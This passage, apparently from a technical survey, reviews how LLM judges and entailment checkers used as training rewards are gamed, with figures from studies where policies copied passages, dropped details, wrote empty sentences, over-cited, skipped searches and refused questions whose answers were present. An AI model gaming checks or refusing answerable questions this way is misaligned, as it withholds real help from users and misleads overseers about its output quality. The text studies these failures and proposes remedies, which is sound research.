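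In their written justifications, the judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label. Developers who read these justifications to check a judge's fairness would miss the influence of the labels. Preferring an expert's answer can be reasonable when a judge can't check the facts, but an attribution judge has the source and doesn't need to rely on reputation.

The effect of an endorsement may depend on the endorser's rank. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with an added line saying which answer someone thought was right. Without the line, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. A wrong endorsement from a first-year medical student lowered this by 1.9 points, one from a chief resident by 9.3 points, and one from a board-certified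 physician by 35.6 points. The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong.

Some other models gave less consistent results. On the same questions, a wrong endorsement from the first-year student raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 18.1 points. A wrong hint shouldn't help, so the model's accuracy without endorsements probably understates its knowledge. These models were also answering questions rather than judging sources. Mammen and colleagues reduced the deference to experts by subtracting a direction associated with expert writing from a model's internal activations, which requires access to the model's weights.

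If attribution judges respond to a source's date and reputation, a policy could increase its reward by citing a recent page from a well-known institution instead of an older or more obscure one that supports the statement better.

### True statements that the source does not contain

Suppose an answer states that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes and cites a museum page that says only that the museum displays her notebooks. The statement is true, but the page doesn't support it. A judge that relies on prior knowledge and accepts the citation makes a false acceptance.

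McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this tendency attestation bias. They asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then paired the hypothesis with a premise that names the same people or places but has a randomly chosen verb phrase, such as "George Bush resided in Texas" for the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Such a premise rarely entails the hypothesis, although a manual check found accidental entailments in 9.6% of the pairs. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly report an entailment if they had already called the hypothesis true.

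*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this bias is harmful only when the model doesn't also recognize the premise as true, because with true premises the correct label tends to agree with whether the hypothesis is true. This helps little in attribution, where a source and a statement can both be true without one supporting the other, as in the Curie example.

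A judge's knowledge can also conflict with the reference it grades against. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to questions with wrong ones and had judges grade against them. To grade correctly, a judge had to accept the half of the answers that matched the wrong reference and reject the half that gave the original answer. The table shows accuracy on a set of science questions, with each wrong reference taken from another question.

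| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the errors were false rejections of answers that matched the incorrect reference. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, so GPT-4o's errors could be almost entirely false rejections, but Qwen2.5-72B's score of 35.1% is too low for that. Even if it rejected every answer that matched the reference, it must have accepted at least about 30% of those that contradicted it. These false acceptances were based on prior knowledge. In the Curie example, the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim, which may make the error even easier to make.

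When the wrong reference matched the judge's own belief, the judge lost almost no accuracy. This indicates that the judges could follow the grading instructions and failed because the reference conflicted with their beliefs. The loss was also smaller for facts that change quickly, perhaps because models hold weaker beliefs about them.

False rejections of this kind would also affect training. If a source contains an error, a response that reports the error accurately is supported under the definition of attribution, but a judge may withhold the reward because the claim conflicts with its prior knowledge. The policy could then learn to avoid claims that conflict with that knowledge, which might include real new discoveries.

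Prompting helped only partly, and a prompt that works for one kind of conflict can make another worse. For GPT-4o, a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2 points, which implies that the judge accepted at least 32% of the answers that contradicted the reference. When the wrong references were more plausible, reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8.

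Studies disagree on whether newer judges still have this problem. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when grading answers, agreed less with people than people did with each other (a Cohen's κ of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) and leaned towards its own knowledge in some of the disagreements. The paper suggests that the bias may be even stronger in frontier models, but it bases this on how GPT-5.2 performs tasks with conflicting information, not on how it grades. Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 is better evidence. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight comparisons, though the test covers short factual answers, not long pages that leave a fact out.

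Judges tested on attribution benchmarks make false acceptances that might come from prior knowledge, but a verdict alone doesn't show its cause. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 and several trained checkers often misjudged statements that the source contradicts, most often by calling them attributable. In an example from *AttributionBench* (2024), GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that a man had become a traitor because he had fallen out of favour with the regime. The model may have relied on prior knowledge about him or misread the source.

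The people who label such benchmarks also use background knowledge. *ExpertQA* (2023) compared TRUE's entailment model with human attribution judgements and found that the model missed many statements that people considered supported. The model requires evidence for every part of a statement, while people fill some gaps from what they know. Some of this is legitimate. A judge needs background knowledge to see that "Red Devils" can mean Manchester United, but it must not use that knowledge to supply a fact that the source omits. If annotators sometimes supply such facts, a benchmark will count a judge's verdict as correct when the judge makes the same error.

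A direct test of the influence of prior knowledge would ask the judge to check true and false statements against pages that cover the same topic but don't address the statements. A judge that relies only on the page should accept both kinds at the same low rate. If it accepted true statements more often, the difference would measure the influence of prior knowledge.

That difference matters in training because the policy has learned many of the same facts as the judge. It could raise its support rate by writing well-known facts from memory and attaching any citation on the same topic. Something similar happened in a summarization run, where a checker accepted true details that the article didn't mention. A separate reward for correct answers would strengthen this habit, since the added facts are usually true, but readers still couldn't confirm them on the cited page. If the policy and the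 judge share a misconception, the judge would also accept false statements based on it, and a panel of judges would help only if some members didn't share it.

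## Training runs rewarded by entailment checkers

Training a policy with an entailment checker as the reward shows which of the checker's weaknesses the policy learns to exploit. In the clearest cases so far, the checker judges the text mostly correctly.

### One-sentence news summaries

Roit and colleagues trained a T5 model with 11 billion parameters to summarize BBC articles in one sentence. The reward was the log-probability of entailment under TRUE's model, combined with a KL penalty of weight α. The articles came from XSum, a dataset that treats an article's opening sentence as its summary and the rest of the article as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest doesn't repeat, and earlier work had found that only 20% of these sentences follow from the source. A model that learns to summarize from XSum therefore learns to add details that aren't in the source.

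Three people rated each summary for a sample of 100 articles. They answered yes-or-no questions and were told to answer no for even a slight deviation. The table compares the share of yes answers with the checker's pass rate on the whole test set.

| Summaries | Accepted by the checker | Supported (people) | Salient (people) | Concise (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
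| Trained, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Trained, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| XSum's own summaries | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

Training helped on all these measures, and the weaker penalty helped more. A second automatic metric, not used in the reward, also rose from 41.1 to 54.8. But the checker still accepted far more summaries than the raters did. The difference between their figures is the smallest possible share of all summaries that the checker wrongly accepted, which was about 37% before training and 38% after. Training mostly replaced summaries that the checker had rejected, while wrongly accepted ones stayed about as common. The raters' standard was strict and somewhat uncertain, since all three agreed on support for only 60% of the summaries.

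Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had found unsupported, all from the run with α = 0.1. In 28 of them, the policy had added a detail, usually a name, number, place or role. One article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The checker accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts it had learned in training. The policy had already learned to invent details by training on XSum, so the result doesn't show that the reward taught it to do so, but the reward did little to discourage it.

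The policy also learned to leave details out. In the run with α = 0.2, the researchers followed the summaries of 200 articles through training and studied 60 whose verdict changed, mostly from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of the 60, the policy had dropped a detail such as a time, place or cause. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. Another summary first reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter after the death of a three-year-old boy. The later version omitted the suspected crime and gave the boy's age as four. The checker accepted that version, although at least one of the two ages was wrong.

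Omitting a detail that the article doesn't support is an improvement, and readers rated the trained model's summaries as more salient than the starting model's. But the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to half the length of XSum's, while the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters, trained with the same settings, barely changed the length of theirs. Roit and colleagues call this reward hacking. They suggest that the KL penalty does less to prevent it when the starting model is small, because a small model doesn't give uninformative summaries a low enough probability.

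The largest model still copied little. With α = 0.1, a measure close to the average length of copied spans rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

### Why a support rate rewards copying

Copying became a much larger problem in the experiments by Pham and colleagues, whose policies wrote longer answers. Each policy received a question with retrieved passages, and its reward was the support rate measured by a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The researchers call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and authored otherwise.

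Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a = n − n_c are authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts, s_a the same share for the authored ones, and ρ = n_c/n the share of sentences that are copied. The number of accepted sentences is n_c·s_c + n_a·s_a, and dividing it by n gives the reward:

R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker's acceptance rates for copied sentences (s_c) and authored ones (s_a) stay fixed, R is linear in the copied share ρ, with slope s_c − s_a. Copying therefore raises the reward whenever the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones. Before training, the checker accepted 95.8% of the copied sentences and 84.7% of the authored ones in Qwen3.5-9B's answers to ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. At those rates, the average score would rise from 0.847 for an answer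 with no copying to about 0.90 for a half-copied one and 0.958 for a fully copied one, even if the model's own writing became no more reliable.

The slope was positive for all four models and all four datasets in this analysis. Without training, keeping the highest-scoring of eight answers also increased the amount of copied text for every model and dataset.

### Copying and the overlap heuristic

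A checker's preference for copied text resembles the lexical overlap heuristic that HANS exposed. That heuristic leads models to accept false entailments, but a sentence copied word for word from the source usually keeps its meaning, so the checker is right to accept it.

Human labels support the distinction between copied sentences and those the model wrote in its own words. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked unsupported passages, 1.9% of copied sentences contain an error, compared with 12.2% of the others. Pham and colleagues calculated these rates from 131,087 sentences without using a checker. The error rate falls from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copied text to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

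Copying therefore exploits an incomplete reward more than it exploits false acceptances by the checker. The checker may still wrongly accept some copied sentences, because a sentence counts as copied when only half its words match, and the other half can add something wrong. The checker also accepted authored sentences more often when their wording was closer to a passage's, from 74.8% of the least similar third to 91.4% of the most similar third. The heuristic may explain part of that difference, but the human labels suggest that much of it arises because the closer sentences are more accurate.

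Copying is sometimes useful. Some applications need exact quotations, and Pham and colleagues cite work that trains models to copy more so that they invent less. The reward becomes a problem when the policy copies instead of answering the question.

### One reward, several shortcuts

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. One run used plain GRPO with no KL penalty, a second added a KL penalty, and a third added a penalty on copied words instead. A fourth used DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of stored answers. The answer with the higher support rate was treated as the preferred one in each pair.

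The table shows the results on ASQA. A sentence is empty if the checker accepts it when given the question instead of the passages. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The empty share counts only authored sentences that the checker accepts. An answer is a refusal if every sentence declines to answer. The last column gives the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

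| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

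Plain GRPO almost reached the maximum reward while the answers lost much of their content. By the end, 81% of them contained no sentence the policy had written itself. If the policy had only copied more and acceptance rates had stayed the same, the reward should have levelled off near 96. It reached 98.9, so the policy probably also became more selective about what it wrote.

A policy can raise its support rate by shortening its answers, because the rate is an average over sentences. An answer with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 2/3, and deleting the unsupported one raises the score to 1. That deletion is useful, but the policy also gains by dropping any sentence that is less likely to be supported than the others, even if it is probably supported and answers the question.

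Llama-3.1-8B raised the same reward in a different way. Under plain GRPO, its answers shrank to about 8 words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8, but the share of expected short answers that appeared in its output fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. The share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer who monitored only copying would have seen an improvement. A smaller version of MiniCheck not used in training accepted 99.8% of the sentences the model wrote rather than copied, which is correct when the passages mention a film or a song.

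The KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying near its starting level, but its answers became shorter and emptier, and it refused more often. The starting model already produced refusals and empty sentences, so the penalty did little to discourage more of them. The heavy-tail theorem doesn't explain this failure, because a support rate can't exceed 1. Pham and colleagues argue that no penalty strength would remove the shortcuts, because a stronger penalty would shrink the gain in reward along with them. They tested only GRPO's usual value, β = 0.04, so how this trade-off works in practice is unknown.

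Different models kept different shortcuts despite the KL penalty. Averaged over five datasets, the refusal rate of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 5.3% to 43.9%. The smaller Llama model refused slightly less often than before, but its share of copied words rose from 40.3% to 49.4%.

The copy penalty subtracted λ times the share of copied words from the reward. To cancel the advantage of copying, Pham and colleagues set λ for each model to the difference s_c − s_a measured on the training questions (0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B). The policy then stopped copying but started refusing to answer. The shares of refusals and empty sentences were both high, and they probably count much of the same text. A question doesn't contain its own answer, so the checker can accept "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" when the question is the only source it is given.

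DPO raised the share of copied words from 38.8% to 44.9% even when the researchers chose pairs whose two answers contained almost equal amounts of copied text. Training the model to prefer better-supported answers was enough to make it copy more from the passages.

### When a refusal is a false acceptance

A refusal is supported only if the passages lack the answer, so a checker that accepts one when they contain the answer makes a false acceptance. The published figures for the copy-penalty run imply that it produced many such errors.

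For ASQA, a language-model judge found the answer in the passages for 663 of the 948 questions, or 70%. The policy refused 64.5% of the questions, so for at least 34% of them it refused even though the passages contained the answer. The average reward was 92.0, so at most 8% of the answers scored zero. The checker must therefore have accepted a false refusal on at least 26% of the questions. This estimate depends on the judge's labels, which a second judge matched for 84% of a sample of 300.

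The refusals under the KL penalty were less harmful. Across all models and datasets, the judge found that 79% of them were for questions whose passages lacked the answer. Under the copy penalty, 47% of the refusals were for questions that the passages answered at least in part. The refusal rate alone can't show whether a policy has become more careful or refuses because that is an easy way to earn reward.

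### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues trace part of the problem to how GRPO distributes the reward. It gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so it can reinforce a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer and discourage a well-supported authored sentence in a low-scoring one. They checked answers from the untrained models, excluding those with zero advantage, and found that GRPO would reinforce 72.0% of the copied sentences, 58.8% of the empty ones and 75.5% of the grounded ones (authored, non-empty sentences that the passages support).

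Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the unit of comparison. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers, and the program splits them into sentences.
2. The copy test gives a sentence zero credit if at least half its words lie in copied runs of five or more words.
3. The vacuity test gives a sentence zero credit if the checker accepts it with the question as the source.
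4. The support test asks the checker for the probability p that the passages support the sentence. The credit is zero if p is 0.5 or less. Otherwise it is 1 − ln p/ln 0.5.
5. The program pools the sentences of all eight answers and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their credits. A sentence with credit r receives the advantage (r − μ)/σ, and every word in the sentence takes that advantage.

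The credit in the fourth step is 0.58 for p = 0.75, 0.85 for p = 0.9 and 0.99 for p = 0.99. A yes-or-no credit would be the same for all three. The graded version gives more credit when the checker's confidence is higher, so it relies more heavily on that confidence.

For example, suppose a group contains six sentences, three with a credit of 1 and three with a credit of 0 because they are copied, empty or unsupported. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the sentences with credit get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whichever answers they belong to. A sentence that fails any test has the lowest advantage in its group, which is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. Deleting an unsupported sentence no longer raises the advantage of its neighbours relative to the rest of the group.

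The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those two datasets and three others. The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. The error rate is the share of authored sentences that Gemma-4-31B, a language-model judge with no role in training, found unsupported. The next column counts authored sentences that the smaller MiniCheck accepted. "Sentence reward" is a baseline that compares sentences but lacks the copy test, the vacuity test and the graded credit.

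| Training | Error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

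The copy penalty had the lowest error rate because its policy wrote so little that could be wrong. ASC lowered the error rate in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, significantly in 14, with a median reduction of 38%. It also raised the number of supported authored sentences in all 20, by a median of 46%. ASC was more useful to readers than GRPO with the KL penalty, even though its average support rate, the training score, was lower (90.6% compared with 92.7%).

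Each test prevented the shortcut it targeted. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B's share of copied words rose to 33.3%, above the starting level. Without the vacuity test, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on one dataset not used in training doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.

These error rates are better for comparing policies than as absolute levels. Gemma's verdict counts as an error only if it gives "Yes" a probability below 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a threshold the researchers chose using half of RAGTruth's human-labelled answers. On a set of how-and-why questions, this threshold gives the untrained Qwen3.5-9B an error rate of 6%, while the smaller MiniCheck rejects 29% of the authored sentences.

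Two human annotators also checked the results without knowing which model had written each sentence. For 250 of these how-and-why questions, they labelled one random authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before ASC training and one from after it. They judged 33.2% of the earlier sentences and 24.8% of the later ones unsupported. This reduction of a quarter is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but it is smaller than the 38% reduction measured with Gemma as the judge for the same model and dataset.

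The annotators also compared whole answers from all four models. In 75 pairs, they preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the starting model's 12 times, and called the rest ties. Chance could explain this difference. They preferred ASC's answers to those of GRPO with the KL penalty somewhat more clearly, by 28 to 14. Two language-model judges rated ASC's answers about equal to the starting model's and better than every baseline's.

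The copy test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A policy could learn to exploit this by changing every fifth word, but this one apparently did not. Sentences just below the copying threshold fell from 11.3% to 9.2% of authored sentences, and near-copies declined in 17 of the 20 combinations. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to do so. The experiments used models of at most 9 billion parameters, and each baseline had only one training run. ASC had several runs on the two Qwen models but one on each Llama model, so the differences between methods could partly reflect variation between runs.

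ASC also discourages useful refusals, because a refusal earns no credit. The model trained with it answered most of the questions that the starting model had rightly declined, and the judge preferred the refusals to these answers. A separate reward for correct refusals might help, but it would need a reliable way to recognize when the passages lack an answer.

### Obvious and repeated claims

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a related weakness in factual precision, the share of an answer's small claims that a knowledge source supports. Factual precision is calculated like the support rate, but the source is typically an encyclopedia rather than a cited page. A biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can earn a perfect score. The researchers deliberately trained models to write obvious or repetitive text, and these models scored over 80% while conveying little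 knowledge. The score is therefore easy to inflate, but an ordinary training run might not produce such text.

Their remedy filters the claims before they reach the checker. The user or a language model first lists facts that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A second model estimates how probable each claim is given such a fact, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. The program then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. This counts ten versions of the same fact only once and removes obvious claims.

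The vacuity test in ASC removes obvious sentences in a similar way, but ASC has no test for repetition. A policy that restated one well-supported fact in three different wordings could earn credit three times. The published results don't show whether this happened. ASC's answers covered 46.8% of the key points in reference answers, up from 45.0% before training. That gain is small next to the 46% increase in supported authored sentences. Many of the new sentences may have replaced copied ones with the same content.

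A sentence can also earn credit without being relevant to the question. In one published example, the user asks for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. The ASC model explains the state and federal rules, then adds that winners of certain jackpots can choose between a single payment and 30 annual ones. That sentence earns credit because the passage supports it, even though the user asked about tax.

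### Citing everything

A policy can also raise its score by changing its citations without changing the statement they support. ALCE's citation recall joins all the cited passages before checking entailment, so an extra citation can add missing support and rarely removes any. Rewarding recall alone would therefore encourage a policy to cite every passage after every sentence, and readers would have to search all of them for the support.

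Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, discouraged irrelevant citations with a reward for citation precision. In their runs with LLaMA-2-7B, each supported sentence added 0.2 points and each unsupported one subtracted 0.2. Each citation also added 0.2 if it helped to support its sentence and subtracted 0.2 if it didn't. A sentence fully supported by one passage would therefore score 0.4 if it cited only that passage, but −0.4 if it also cited four irrelevant ones. A third reward covered correct answers, because training on citation quality alone reduced the number of expected answers in the text.

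Huang and colleagues' best training method raised citation precision on ASQA from 68.0 to 76.3 and recall from 74.8 to 77.8, but it did not eliminate needless citations. In the trained model's answers to 30 questions, they found that 31.6% of the citation errors were redundant citations, which corresponds to 6 of 19. Some occurred when none of the retrieved passages was relevant and the model answered from memory but cited passages anyway. They also noticed that answers had become more extractive. They never removed the precision reward by itself, so the study doesn't show how much over-citation that reward prevented.

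*RSAT* includes that comparison for citations of table cells. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy gave each reasoning step a parsimony score, which was 1 for up to three cited cells and fell linearly to 0 at eight. They weighted this score at 0.2 and the entailment reward at 0.5. Going from two cited cells to six therefore lowers the reward by 0.12, so the policy benefits only if the extra cells raise the entailment probability by more than 0.24.

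Without the parsimony term, the policies cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average parsimony score fell from 0.89 before reinforcement learning to 0.60 after it, so the other rewards had trained the policy to cite more. Its final entailment score was lower without the parsimony term (0.952) than with it (0.977), and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a larger difference in the same direction. Citing more cells may have been an easy way to find support early in training but a hindrance later, since unrelated values make the evidence harder for the checker to interpret.

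The *RSAT* policies also wrote less, and some came to write a single reasoning step, although their training examples had three or four. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy attribute the shorter outputs to the parsimony term, but that term counts cells per step and doesn't reward using fewer steps. The entailment reward is a more likely cause, because it is averaged over the steps, so a policy can raise it by keeping only the step most likely to be judged as entailed. Answer accuracy rose during training, so the missing steps may have been unnecessary. The researchers leave open whether the policies had become concise or had cut too much.

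## Training runs rewarded by language-model verifiers

A language model used in a reward can do jobs that an entailment checker can't, such as splitting an answer into single facts or judging its relevance. To see how the choice of verifier affects training, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, 2026) trained one medical question-answering agent under four interchangeable verifiers, three of which used language models.

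### One agent, four verifiers

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 1,513 medical questions. Before answering, it could search a collection of medical texts and request a check of its draft. The verifier split the text into claims and used the retrieved passages to label each one as entailed, neutral or contradicted.

- **Log-probability scoring:** Each sentence counts as a claim. Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, doesn't write a verdict. The program derives the label from the model's log-probabilities.
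- **Classifier:** PubMedBERT, with 110 million parameters, labels each sentence. After training on pairs of clinical sentences, it got 84.1% of the test pairs right.
- **Hybrid:** GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into single facts, and Meditron scores them as above.
- **GPT-4o-mini:** The model does both jobs in one call, with a prompt that penalizes neutral verdicts.

The reward for an answer was

R = B · (1 + φ) + P.

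The verifier's labels and confidence determine φ, an average over the claims. An entailed claim contributes the verifier's confidence, a neutral claim contributes 0, and a contradicted claim contributes −1.5 times the confidence. P is a penalty of 0.5 for a missing answer tag or 0.3 for an answer under 50 characters. The base reward B gives 0.58 weight to an exact match with a reference answer and 0.25 to word overlap (F1). The remaining 0.17 depends only on length, and any answer of at least 80 characters gets the full amount.

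Ji and colleagues multiplied the two parts of the reward so that supported claims couldn't make up for a wrong answer, but the length term weakens this protection. The trained policies had an F1 of about 0.2, and a long free-text answer almost never matches a reference exactly, so the answer score B is about 0.22, of which 0.17 is for length. A completely wrong answer of 80 characters also gets 0.17 for length, and confident verdicts of support can double its reward to 0.33. This is higher than the 0.22 that a better answer gets when its claims are all judged neutral.

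### When nearly every verdict is the same

With log-probability scoring, the verifier labeled 97–99% of claims neutral, so φ was almost always 0 and the answers in a group differed only in B and P. Ji and colleagues call this signal collapse.

A verifier that accepts nearly everything loses its signal in the same way. Suppose each answer contains one claim and the eight verdicts in a group are independent. If the verifier accepts 3% of claims, all eight verdicts agree in 78% of groups and can't help to rank the answers. This happens in 1% of groups at a 54% acceptance rate and in 30% at an 86% rate. By this measure, an 86% rate is less informative than a 54% one, although Ji and colleagues describe verifiers with high acceptance rates as giving a strong signal.

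They traced the neutral verdicts by changing one part of the log-probability pipeline at a time. The program cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, leaving only one or two sentences of a passage. Raising the limit to 768 tokens raised the support rate from 0% to 35.7%. Using GPT-4o-mini to split the answers into claims raised it to 37.5%, and using it to judge the claims as well raised it to between 65.6% and 77.5%. Much of the collapse was therefore false rejection caused by truncation, although Ji and colleagues attribute it specifically to log-probability scoring.

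The effect of longer evidence is also less certain than it appears from these figures. According to one appendix, every training and evaluation run used the 768-token limit. Another appendix lists a checkpoint with the longer evidence among those whose support rate stayed at 0%.

Losing the verifier's signal did not stop training, because B and P still varied. The policy trained with the collapsed verifier reached a BERTScore of 0.599, compared with 0.538 for the untrained model. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, here one written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini accepted 80.1% of the claims in this policy's answers. Ji and colleagues credit the automatic checking step, which made the policy keep to the required format regardless of the verdicts.

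### Short answers, no searches, then Chinese

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts varied, but the policy learned to raise its reward without answering better. The table lists the successive changes Ji and colleagues made.

| Training setup | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as verifier | Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters |
| Penalty for very short answers or missing tags added | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of samples made no search |
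| Bonus of 0.1 for searching added | 96.6% of samples searched, but length fell to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches, checks and turns added | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
| Instruction to answer in English added | The Chinese answers disappeared |

The first shortcut works as it does with a support rate, because φ is also an average. Suppose an answer has B = 0.22 and four claims, three entailed and one contradicted, all with a confidence of 0.9. Its φ is 0.34 and its reward is 0.29. An answer with the same B and a single entailed claim earns 0.41, as much as one with four entailed claims.

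The search avoidance is harder to explain. In the evaluation, answers without retrieved evidence counted as 0% supported. If training treated them the same way, φ would have been 0, and the policy would have lost any bonus for entailed claims when it stopped searching. Avoiding search would then have raised the reward only if searching had led to enough contradictions to make φ negative. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have accepted claims based on its own medical knowledge when it had no passages. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

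Ji and colleagues suggest that the verifier was less likely to mark Chinese answers as contradicted, because its prompt was written for English, and that these answers earned a comparable F1. But even an F1 of zero would have lowered the policy's base reward by only about 0.05, since the policy would have kept the 0.17 for length. Llama-3.1-8B did not switch languages, so this shortcut probably depended on how much Chinese the Qwen policy had already learned.

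The last fix removed the Chinese answers, but searches apparently remained rare. The policy with the same BERTScore and format scores as the final setup averaged 0.31 searches per question, so it wrote at least 69% of its answers without searching. Its reported support rate was still 88.2%, which would hardly be possible if all those answers had counted as unsupported.

Ji and colleagues' training curves show the whole sequence of shortcuts in a single run without countermeasures. The verifier's reward levelled off around step 50, length fell around step 60, the number of searches fell around step 110, and text in other languages appeared around step 140. Ji and colleagues conclude that each countermeasure exposed the next shortcut, but in this run the policy found the shortcuts without any countermeasures. The countermeasures may still have made some shortcuts more attractive.

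### How much the medical runs establish

The main recommendation is to prefer a classifier with a moderate support rate over a verifier that accepts most claims. The table shows the results behind this recommendation, averaged over four test sets with 1,479 questions.

| Verifier in training | BERTScore | F1 | Reported support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability scoring | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0% (80.1% according to GPT-4o-mini) |
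| Classifier | 0.600 | 0.215 | 54.0% |
| Hybrid | 0.565 | 0.186 | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.591 | 0.184 | 86.1% |

The classifier's lead over GPT-4o-mini is 0.009 in BERTScore, and each configuration had only one training run. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this gap could be noise but still treat the order as robust, although their other results suggest it isn't. In a separate comparison, they kept the checking step but gave the verdicts no weight in the reward, which should be nearly equivalent to using a collapsed verifier. That policy scored 0.576 instead of 0.599, a difference more than twice the classifier's lead. The collapsed verifier also matched the classifier on BERTScore, so the verdicts may have contributed little to that score.

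Shortcuts don't explain the GPT-4o-mini run's lower score well either. The policy in the table still made 0.94 searches per question and used the answer tags 98.3% of the time.

The support rates are difficult to compare because it is unclear which model computed them. Ji and colleagues state that GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reward in one configuration, also computed the evaluation's support rates. If so, training with the classifier produced less grounded answers (54.0%) than training with almost no verifier signal (80.1%). If the 54.0% instead comes from the classifier's own verdicts, it can't be compared with GPT-4o-mini's 86.1%. Another table gives 80.1% for the classifier, along with the BERTScore and tag rate that belong to the log-probability run, so someone may have copied the wrong row. For the hybrid verifier with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, one table gives 53.2% and another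 gives 93.0%.

That smaller policy also weakens the evidence for a link between high acceptance and shortcuts. Its support rate with the same classifier was 85.3%, but it kept the required format and had an F1 of 0.217. Ji and colleagues suggest that a smaller model can find fewer shortcuts, but acceptance rate and exploitability may also be separate properties. GPT-4o-mini's prompt also discouraged neutral verdicts, so a different prompt might have changed both the acceptance rate and the shortcuts.

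Ji and colleagues also claim that regularization can't prevent the shortcuts, but they never varied the KL penalty from 0.001, so they didn't test whether keeping the policy closer to the starting model would help. Their evidence comes from multiplying the verifier reward φ by 0.5, 1 or 2, which only shows how the policy responds to a weaker or stronger reward. At 0.5, the support rate under GPT-4o-mini was still 74.3% and the BERTScore fell to 0.547. GPT-4o-mini beat the classifier on BERTScore at 0.5 (0.547 to 0.531) and at 2 (0.584 to 0.545), so the classifier led only at 1, the weight used for the main results.

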